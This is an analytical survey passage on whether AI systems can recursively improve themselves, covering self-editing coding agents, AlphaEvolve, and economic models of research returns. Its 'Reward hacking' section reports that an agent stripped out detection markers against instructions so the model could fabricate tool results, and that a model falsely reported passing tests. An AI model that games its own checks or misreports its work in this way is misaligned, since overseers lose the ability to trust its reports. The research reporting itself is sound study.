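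A steady gain of 15 points a year resembles the fixed gain δ in Chalmers's argument. The trend covers a period in which developers adopted several new methods, so it is better evidence for gains from a succession of methods than any single scaling law.

The steady rise in the index doesn't prove the induction premise, partly because the inputs grew as well. If every tenfold increase in spending adds 15 points, the index will rise steadily as long as spending grows tenfold each year, and will level off when spending does. The premise is also about what increasingly intelligent machines can design, whereas people did most of the design work behind this trend. And a steady rise on the index could be an accelerating or slowing rise on another measure that ranks the models in the same order.

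A steady trend doesn't refute the premise either, though some critics argue as if it did. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, infers from smooth scaling laws that AI shows no sign of improving itself. His chart of progress from 2012 to 2025 shows no sudden acceleration, but he calculated the line from the growth in computing power, using the 2020 scaling law, so it would have been smooth regardless of how well the models performed.

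El Louadi also notes that annual gains on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose. Gains had to shrink as scores approached the maximum of 100%, so the decline does not necessarily indicate diminishing returns.

An early record can also look steady when the process behind it is about to change. If machines did 1% of the work of designing new models this year, and their share doubled annually, people would still do most of the work five years from now. The machines' contribution would have little effect on the index for most of that time. To test the premise, researchers would have to separate the gains due to people and larger budgets from those due to the models themselves.

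## Coding agents that rewrite their own programs

Researchers can separate these contributions on a small scale by freezing the language model and letting the software around it edit itself. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and change code until it has finished a programming task. Coding agents suit this kind of experiment because they are themselves made of code. Improving one is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming might also get better at improving itself.

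### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe the best-known system of this kind, which uses tests where the original Gödel machine requires proofs. It starts with one simple agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other displays a whole file or overwrites it. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
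2. A second language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The tasks came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of reported problems to fix in real Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. Over 80 iterations, with one new agent in each, the best SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, the starting agent solved 14.0% and the best later agent solved 38.0%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

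On the full Polyglot set, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The starting agent did equally well on the sample and the full set, so the sample wasn't unusually easy. The best agent probably did better on the sample than on the full set because the search picked the top scorer out of dozens of agents, and some of its lead was luck.

The successful changes were sensible software engineering. Agents wrote a tool that could display selected lines and replace a single passage. They also began to attempt a task several times, using what they had learned from earlier attempts, and had a language model choose the best attempt.

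### How much came from better editors

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one element missing.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

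When the starting agent did all the editing, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system. Nearly two-thirds of the gain therefore didn't depend on the editor getting better. On Polyglot, the score rose by 14 points, compared with 24 in the full system. The remaining 10 or 11 points are evidence of recursive self-improvement, since the only planned difference was that improved agents did the editing. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did the editing.

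One weakness of this evidence is that the full SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much as the version with a fixed editor, which cost about $10,000. Better agents tend to cost more to run, so some of their advantage may come from using more computing power per task. Luck is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

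The archive keeps old agents, so the best score can never fall and the curve climbs in steps. With a fixed editor, most of the gains came early and then tapered off. In the full system, an ancestor of the best agent scored lower than its own parent at iteration 56, and the best agent appeared some time later. A search that discarded every agent that scored below its parent would have missed it. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains, and 80 iterations are far too few to tell, since even 50,000 generations of bacteria left some doubt about whether their fitness was approaching a ceiling.

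The strategy of always editing the highest-scoring version imitates the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), another system from 2025. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), SICA raised its own score from 17% to 53% on a random sample of SWE-bench tasks. But *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies saturation of the agent's software as the critical negative result of the SICA work.

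### The parts that stayed fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed its language models, its tests or its rule for choosing parents. Each of these can limit how far it improves.

Suppose a language model sometimes solves each of 70 tasks in a set of 100 and never solves the other 30. Software that runs the model several times on each task and picks the best answer can bring the score close to 70. Better tools may bring a few more tasks within reach, but every idea still comes from the same model. The choice of model mattered a great deal in practice. One agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues switched the model, the same agent scored 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini.

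With the starting agent's software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 19.0%, slightly less than its predecessor, so the better model alone did not raise the score. The improved software therefore added about 40 points with the newer model and 10 with o3-mini. The agent evolved on Polyglot helped other models much less, adding only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues take this too as a sign that the improvements generalise, but gains that small could easily be noise.

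The tests set a limit because no agent can score above 100%, and once several agents solve every task, the scores can't show which is best. Faulty tests can lower the limit further. The SWE-bench scores from 2025 are now dated, and the benchmark has lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the set. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these problems, or about one in six of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Comparisons between versions of one system on the same tasks are more trustworthy than the scores alone.

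The rule for choosing parents gives each agent the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is its score as a fraction and n is its number of working offspring. An agent with no offspring has a weight of 0.50 if it scores 50% and 0.047 if it scores 20%, so the system is about ten times as likely to choose the better one. After nine working offspring, the better agent's weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to be chosen. At high scores the rule hardly distinguishes between agents. One that scores 90% is only 3% more likely to become a parent than one that scores 80%, and the rule excludes any agent with a perfect score.

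This rule slows the search more than it limits it. An agent with an imperfect score always has some chance of becoming a parent, so with unlimited time the rule would not block any path through such agents. But a run of 80 iterations can easily miss a promising path.

### Reward hacking

An agent can also raise its score without doing the task any better, which researchers call reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues observed this when they used the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model's input was very long, it sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool and made up the results. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

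To detect this, the researchers had the agent's software add special markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. Agents could score up to 2 points, and the search ran for 150 iterations. One agent scored 1.67 through genuine improvements, and its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting invented results from the text. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the model could still invent results without being detected.

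The researchers hid the detection code from the agents and report that hacking was more frequent when the code was visible. They found no sign of cheating in the main experiments, although the model that proposed improvements could see the private tests.

This kind of cheating is especially problematic for a self-improving system, because an agent that can edit all its own code can also edit the parts that produce the evidence used to judge it. A search that favours high scores would select the agent that scored 2.0 over the one that scored 1.67 without cheating, and its descendants would inherit the trick. One precaution is to keep the test out of the agent's reach. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a system called AIDE² that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. This makes cheating harder, but the evaluation is then another part that the system can't improve.

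### Better ways of choosing and editing agents

Several later systems loosen one of these restrictions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes the rule for choosing parents, using the combined results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks and its descendants solve 60 of 200, while agent B solves 20 of 50 and its descendants solve 120 of 200. A has the better individual score, but B and its descendants together solve 56% of their tasks, compared with 36% for A's family, so the system will usually choose B. The choice is partly random so that families with few results can still be chosen.

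*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing an agent's true long-term productivity would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that productivity from the descendants the agent has already produced. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which again left the language model unchanged, scored 56.7% on a sample of 60 SWE-bench tasks. With a sample that small, chance alone could move a score by about 12 points either way. The Decoder reports that the machine matched or beat agents designed by people while using much less computing power. An agent it evolved with GPT-5-mini also worked well with the larger GPT-5.

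In earlier systems, the editor usually worked from one failed attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets it compare an agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same software scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, but how much the software contributed to that score depends on how well the model does without it.

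A gain of 42.5 points on Polyglot can't happen again, because only 6.7 points remain. Liu and colleagues' mathematical model has a similar limit. It represents an agent as a list of L features, each either right or wrong, and a task as a test that requires k of them to be right. If d features are wrong, the chance of solving a task is ((L − d)/L)^k. With 100 features and five needed for each task, an agent with 20 wrong features solves 33% of tasks, one with 10 wrong solves 59%, and one with none wrong solves them all. Liu and colleagues prove that, in this model, comparing attempts speeds up improvement by making each edit more likely to fix a wrong feature. But the model assumes that a perfect design exists, so it can't show that improvement continues indefinitely.

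### Agents that edit their improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve, and they wrote it for programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another, the editor, that modifies both parts.

In programming, this extra freedom made little difference. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's. The freedom mattered more on two other tasks, predicting which research papers a conference had accepted and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The original Darwin Gödel Machine typically scored zero on both. Hyperagents predicted 71% of the conference decisions correctly, compared with 59% for a version of the original that people had adapted to the task, and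 scored slightly higher than the adapted version on the robot task. Neither lead was statistically significant. Hyperagents therefore replaced the human customisation but didn't clearly improve on it.

Some of their changes would be useful for almost any task. They wrote code to track scores across generations and kept notes for later agents. In one note, they recorded that an edit had gone too far, because the latest agent was accepting 94% of papers, and in another they described a correction.

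Zhang and colleagues then tested whether hyperagents from these two tasks could improve agents at a new one, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the editor and gave it 50 iterations. The original editor typically left the score at zero, while the transferred hyperagents reached 63%. Transferring only the editor gave 62%, compared with 10% for transferring only the part that does tasks. This is good evidence that the system had improved its ability to improve. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, though, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

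The next experiment ran for 200 iterations and let the editor keep changing. The transferred hyperagents reached 64%, only one point more than they had reached in 50 iterations with a frozen editor. Hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61%, and the three-point difference was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have saved time without raising the final level much, whereas an intelligence explosion would need the advantage to persist or grow.

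Zhang and colleagues note that gains are harder to make at higher scores, but see signs that improvements can accumulate. Their system also raised an existing grading program's score on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. They acknowledge that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The language models, tasks and evaluation methods stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

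A few systems allow other parts to change. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which improves its search strategy by replaying records of past discoveries but leaves the coding agent unchanged. Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators along with its agents, so its standards can rise as the agents improve.

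Some researchers are also trying to rely less on tests. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) uses a judge to compare agents before any test has finished, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) studies whether agents can decide which changes to keep without testing them on tasks. This could greatly reduce the computation needed for the search, and it would remove the limit imposed by a fixed set of tests. But a system with no independent check may keep changes that only appear to be improvements.

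### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has improved the training of the kind of language model it runs on, something none of these coding agents has done. It does not edit its own program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs that might solve a given problem. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results.

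AlphaEvolve runs on Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one important kernel (a small routine that does heavy arithmetic) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 18.7% less time (1 − 1/1.23). If this cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of the original total. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have cut training time by only about 5.3%.

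Training is also only part of producing a new model. Suppose the whole process takes 300 days, of which training takes 100. Cutting training time by 1% shortens the process to 299 days, or by a third of 1%. If the developer instead used the saved day for more training, the model would be trained with about 1% more computation. Under the scaling law for language models, with its 2024 constants, this would lower the reducible part of the model's error by less than 0.2%. A version of AlphaEvolve running on that model would be hard to distinguish from the old one.

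Small savings can be valuable, and they can add up. Google Cloud reports that a scheduling method found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The Decoder reports a speed-up of up to 32.5% in another kernel, FlashAttention. Twenty successive cuts of 1% would reduce training time by 18%. For the process to sustain itself, however, each improved model would have to find further savings of a similar size, but developers are likely to work on the most expensive routines first.

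People also do much of the work in AlphaEvolve's searches, including stating the goal and supplying a starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Whether a system has repeated the whole cycle

In a complete cycle, a system would improve the training of its language model, switch to the new model, and use it to improve training again. As of late 2026, no published system seems to have done this with a measured gain each time. AlphaEvolve completed the first step, and Google may well have run later versions on Gemini models that benefited from the faster kernel. But a 1% saving is too small to show that the second round of discoveries depended on the first. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* also warns that more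 efficient training doesn't prove a model is more capable, which needs separate evidence.

Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) judge in their preprint on introspection that no deployed system has convincingly improved its underlying ability to improve. The transferred hyperagents are a small counterexample if research prototypes count, because they became better at producing better agents. But their language model stayed frozen, so the judgement still looks right for the cycle as a whole.

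Cost is a large part of the explanation. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper says that an agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its own language model, but leaves this for future work because training takes so much computing power. The method tries many changes and discards the failures, and about half the agents it produced could no longer edit code. If every attempt required training a model for $1 million, 80 attempts would cost $80 million. Researchers could test changes on small models first, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. For now, only organisations that already train large models can afford many experiments of this kind.

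## AI laboratories that use AI to do AI research

The companies that train the largest language models can afford such experiments, and they already use their models to write code, run tests and look for better training methods. People still do much of the work, but this use of AI is closer to the process Good described than any other existing method.

Better AI supplies more research effort, but improvements get harder to find. Economists have models of how these opposing effects combine, and in the simplest of them, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on a single number.

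### A model of the loop

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) imagine a company whose AI systems do all its AI research. They hold its computing power fixed, so further progress must come from software, which includes algorithms, training data and the programs around a model. They count software as having doubled when the same computing power can run twice as many equally capable copies of an AI. They convert gains in speed or ability into an equivalent number of extra copies.

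The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, so 200 researchers add as much in one year as 100 do in two.

Suppose software doubles in a month. The company now has twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more research, because cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of

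2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1.2, each doubling requires 1.78 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.8, each doubling requires 2.38 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long. The table shows how many months a series of doublings takes if the first takes one month.

| r | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 40 doublings | In the long run |
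|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 9.1 | Infinitely many within 9.2 months |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | One doubling a month forever |
| 0.8 | 25 | 164 | 5,407 (about 450 years) | Passes every level, ever more slowly |

Software can't really become infinitely good, so the first row only means that the formula must fail before 9.2 months are up.

Davidson and Houlden's full model adds two complications. Leaving out constants of scale, it is

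dS/dt = R^λ · S^(1−β), where R = L^α · C^(1−α).

S is the level of software, L is research labour, which grows in proportion to S, and C is the fixed computing power available for experiments. The larger β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, and α is the importance of labour relative to computing power. In this version r equals λα/β, and progress still speeds up only if r is above 1, but the doubling time changes more gradually. With the typical values Davidson and Houlden use (λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5), each doubling at r = 1.2 takes 0.97 times as long as the last, and S becomes infinite in the formula after about 29 times the first doubling time.

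All three rows of the table describe an endless series of doublings. If we count each doubling as a gain of fixed size, the induction premise holds even at r = 0.8, although there is no explosion. The premise fails if r falls to zero. These are gains in software, though, and running twice as many copies of an AI doesn't make any of them more intelligent.

### Earlier arguments about returns

Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed the same balance before anyone had much data on it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the growth of intelligence as the "optimization power" applied to improving a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. In the simple model above, r is greater than 1 if recalcitrance falls as software improves. Bostrom was uncertain how recalcitrance would behave, but he found it plausible that AI could go from the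 human level to superintelligence in days or weeks.

Hominid brains kept growing for several million years, and Yudkowsky inferred that larger brains brought increasing returns over that period, presumably because the way brains worked was improving too. This is reasonable evidence that returns need not shrink as intelligence rises. But these were returns on brain tissue added by natural selection, so they don't directly show what designers gain from extra intelligence, which is what the premise is about.

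François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. His main point was that a whole civilisation designs an AI, using books, computers and institutions, so a machine more intelligent than any one person would still be unable to build one more intelligent than itself. This is the difficulty with treating "us" as the first designer in Chalmers's proof. Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that a civilisation had also built up the human understanding of Go, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed it in three days. The example refutes the general claim that one system can't surpass what many people have achieved together. It is weaker evidence about AI research, which has no fixed rules for determining success and where each experiment can take a lot of computing power.

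Chollet also argued that such feedback loops are common and don't explode. Better robots help make better robots, and science produces tools for more science, but other parts of each system become bottlenecks, and progress ends up linear or levels off. Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially for a long time because people find ways around bottlenecks. He is right that this contradicts Chollet's claim that no complex system grows exponentially. But the population was growing too, so the example doesn't show that a loop can sustain itself when its other inputs are fixed.

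Chollet and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing about science itself. Chollet wrote that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, although far more people worked on it. Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent progress had been linear, but blamed bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from scratch. AI systems could avoid the second problem by copying what they know. But if exponentially growing effort yields only linear progress, r keeps falling towards zero. Yudkowsky offered no measurement of how much of the slowdown came from the scientists and how much from the difficulty of the problems.

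### Falling research productivity

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that steady progress took more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Falling research productivity is compatible with a high r, though the paper is often cited against an intelligence explosion.

In semiconductors, for example, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up the same pace took 18 times as much research effort, or about 4.2 doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings in transistors for each doubling in effort, so r was roughly 5. This didn't lead to explosive growth because the chips weren't doing the research. Doubling the number of transistors didn't add any engineers, so companies had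 to hire more.

Progress could still accelerate once AI supplies the research effort, despite the finding that ideas get harder to find. But that finding contradicts the assumption that a fixed team will keep producing gains at the same rate. Nothing about software can be inferred from a high r for chips.

### Estimates for AI software

The best data Davidson and Houlden found come from Epoch AI, which estimated that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research effort. Davidson and Houlden adjusted this figure in five steps to estimate a value for AI research after full automation.

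| Reason for the change | r |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other methods used after pretraining add further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments will stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers will no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Returns will get worse before AI can take over the research | 1.2 |

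Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they think there is about a 60% chance that progress will speed up at first.

Most of this calculation rests on judgement. The first step doubles r because Davidson and Houlden assume that a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to two doublings of software. They mention small machine-learning experiments that suggest 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. This uncertainty matters because the final value of r would be about 1.0, right at the threshold, with 1.7 and about 1.5, well above it, with 2.5.

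*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct method. If progress is steady, the returns to research equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper estimates that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a value of 1. Its measure of effort includes computing power, so this value isn't quite the same as Davidson and Houlden's r.

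This method is only as accurate as the growth rates it uses. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only pretraining and others cover all algorithmic progress. If effort triples every year, these estimates imply returns from 0.4 to 2.1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find suggestive evidence that returns are high enough for progress to accelerate, but they consider the data weak and the models badly specified.

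### Returns as software improves

Even a perfect measurement of r would describe only the period it covered. Thorstad objected that Chalmers relied on a single observation. Estimates of r improve on this by using years of data, but people did nearly all the research then, and the AI systems they built were mostly well below the human level. An argument for an explosion needs r to stay above 1 for many doublings beyond the range of those data.

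Davidson and Houlden assume that software has a ceiling and that r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero there. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 30 doublings away, r falls by 0.04 with each doubling. After five doublings, r is down to 1 and software is 32 times as good as at the start. Progress slows from then on, and software never becomes more than about a billion times as good as at the start.

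Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. Part of this estimate comes from comparing such an AI with people. They assume that training it would take about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations and that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning, so people learn roughly 10,000 times as efficiently as the AI. The rest comes from guesses about how far machines could surpass human learning, for example with better teaching material. They call this a "massive remaining uncertainty".

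With these assumptions, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone will produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and a 20% chance that they will produce more than ten. For comparison, the field took three years to go from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT. The result depends heavily on the starting speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation would immediately make software progress about eight times faster, and this alone could produce several years of progress in one year even if r were slightly below 1.

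Nobody has measured how r changes near a ceiling, and the straight-line decline is an assumption made for convenience. If r instead fell from 1.2 to 0.8 and stayed there, progress would become very slow after an initial burst but would never stop. Past data can't show which of these will happen, for the same reason that the records of Lenski's bacteria can't show whether fitness has a limit.

### Computing power for experiments

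AI systems that do research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to come up with them. In 2024, only about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

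How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Suppose AI gives a company 900 times as much research labour, the amount Davidson and Houlden assume, while its computing power stays the same. If research effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing power, it rises 30-fold. Davidson and Houlden use a formula of this type and, after allowing for duplicated work, get a 15-fold increase in the pace of progress.

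If labour (L) and computing power (C) are poor substitutes for each other, effort might equal 2/(1/L + 1/C), where both start at 1. With computing power fixed, 900 times as much labour would less than double effort, and no further increase in labour would double it, so the loop would stall almost immediately.

Past data help little in choosing between these formulas, because AI companies hired people and bought chips at the same time. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the two using changes in their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 forecast guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would make them only 40% slower. That would make computing power less than half as important as Davidson and Houlden assume. However, a guess about a tenfold cut may not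 hold for AIs doing research, if each has hundreds of times less computing power than a human researcher has now.

Researchers could respond to a shortage of computing power by choosing experiments more carefully, running smaller ones and making fewer mistakes. But some discoveries may show up only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped large models much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would be useless without larger training runs, and capabilities would stop rising if computing power did. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train them. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work on a small scale.

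Experiments also take time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models a researcher who picks ideas from a list and tests them one at a time, with every test taking equally long. Suppose one researcher deliberately picks a productive idea 10% of the time, another does so 90% of the time, and both otherwise choose at random. The second can be at most nine times as fast. If a tenth of the ideas on the list are productive, random choices sometimes succeed, and the second is only 4.8 times as fast.

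The limit follows from the assumption that intelligence affects only the choice of idea. A more intelligent researcher might think of ideas that aren't on the list, or find a quicker test. Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in purely digital fields, where tests can be fast, and much of AI research is purely digital. Still, if a training run takes three months, even a very intelligent researcher has to wait three months for the result.

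A company that earns more from better models can also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this second loop, through revenue, can combine with the first to produce an acceleration that software improvements alone would not. The revenue loop is slower because factories and power plants take years to build, and it makes progress depend on customers and investors as well as on the AI systems.

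### Reports from the laboratories in 2026

Several companies published figures in 2026 on how much AI contributes to their research. The most striking figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, comes from a task in which Claude has to make a model's training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold over successive versions of Claude. This is impressive programming, but this kind of task suits AI best because a computer can measure the result exactly. The original code must also have left a great deal of room for improvement, and code that engineers have already optimised leaves much less.

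According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI can make programs longer without making them better. In a comparison that comes closer to measuring research judgement, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better decisions about AI research than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

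In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The figure measures who does the work, not how fast it advances, and a company may hand over the easiest quarter of its tasks first. Anthropic has not reported that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

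OpenAI's figures mainly show how much AI its researchers use. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. A company wouldn't spend this much on tools it considered useless, but spending is an input to research, and some of it may go to work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

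Staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity vary widely. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers reported being about 4 times as productive. People can badly misjudge this effect. In 2025, METR timed experienced programmers on real tasks and found that AI tools slowed them down.

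METR also ran a test in which agents had to do the research themselves. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that a further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and let each spend up to $10,000.

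The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding more. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot picking apples. It quickly takes the fruit within its reach, after which a second robot of the same height would not help, but a taller one would. The plateau therefore limits what one model can achieve, but not what its successors can. For the loop to continue without people, though, the improvements that one model finds would have to be enough to build a more capable one.

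### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues combined such figures to estimate how strong the whole loop is. They ask whether progress would speed up if the number of people and chips stayed the same. In their model it does if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the returns to research, which they put at 1
- the percentage increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
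- the number of index points that come from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency

The second quantity must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

For a rough comparison, they spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, which comes to 9% a point. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

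This conclusion is reasonable but depends on uncertain estimates. If algorithms have been improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one of the paper's sources estimates, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the reported gain would exceed it. However, the reported gain is probably an overestimate. If the gain is instead 1.4- to twofold, as in METR's survey, each point is worth only 2% to 4%. The average could also mask a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those was worth about 19%. In a note on an earlier version of the paper, METR (2026) called the calculation "very loose", and two of the note's authors wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

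The loop could cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of the process than others, and the parts it improves less will then become bottlenecks. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising training code, from the broad abilities that most other work requires. Progress in narrow abilities could accelerate for some time without much effect on the broad ones.

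It may be hard to notice when the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, because the first gains can be small. Heavy spending on chips can also produce rapid progress while the number is well below 1, which could be mistaken for a sign that the threshold has been crossed.

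AI companies could settle some of these questions by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on the share of research budgets spent on running AI models, one of the most important inputs to their calculation. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to see how well one replaces the other. This experiment would be expensive with human researchers, but a company could run a cheaper version with AI researchers.
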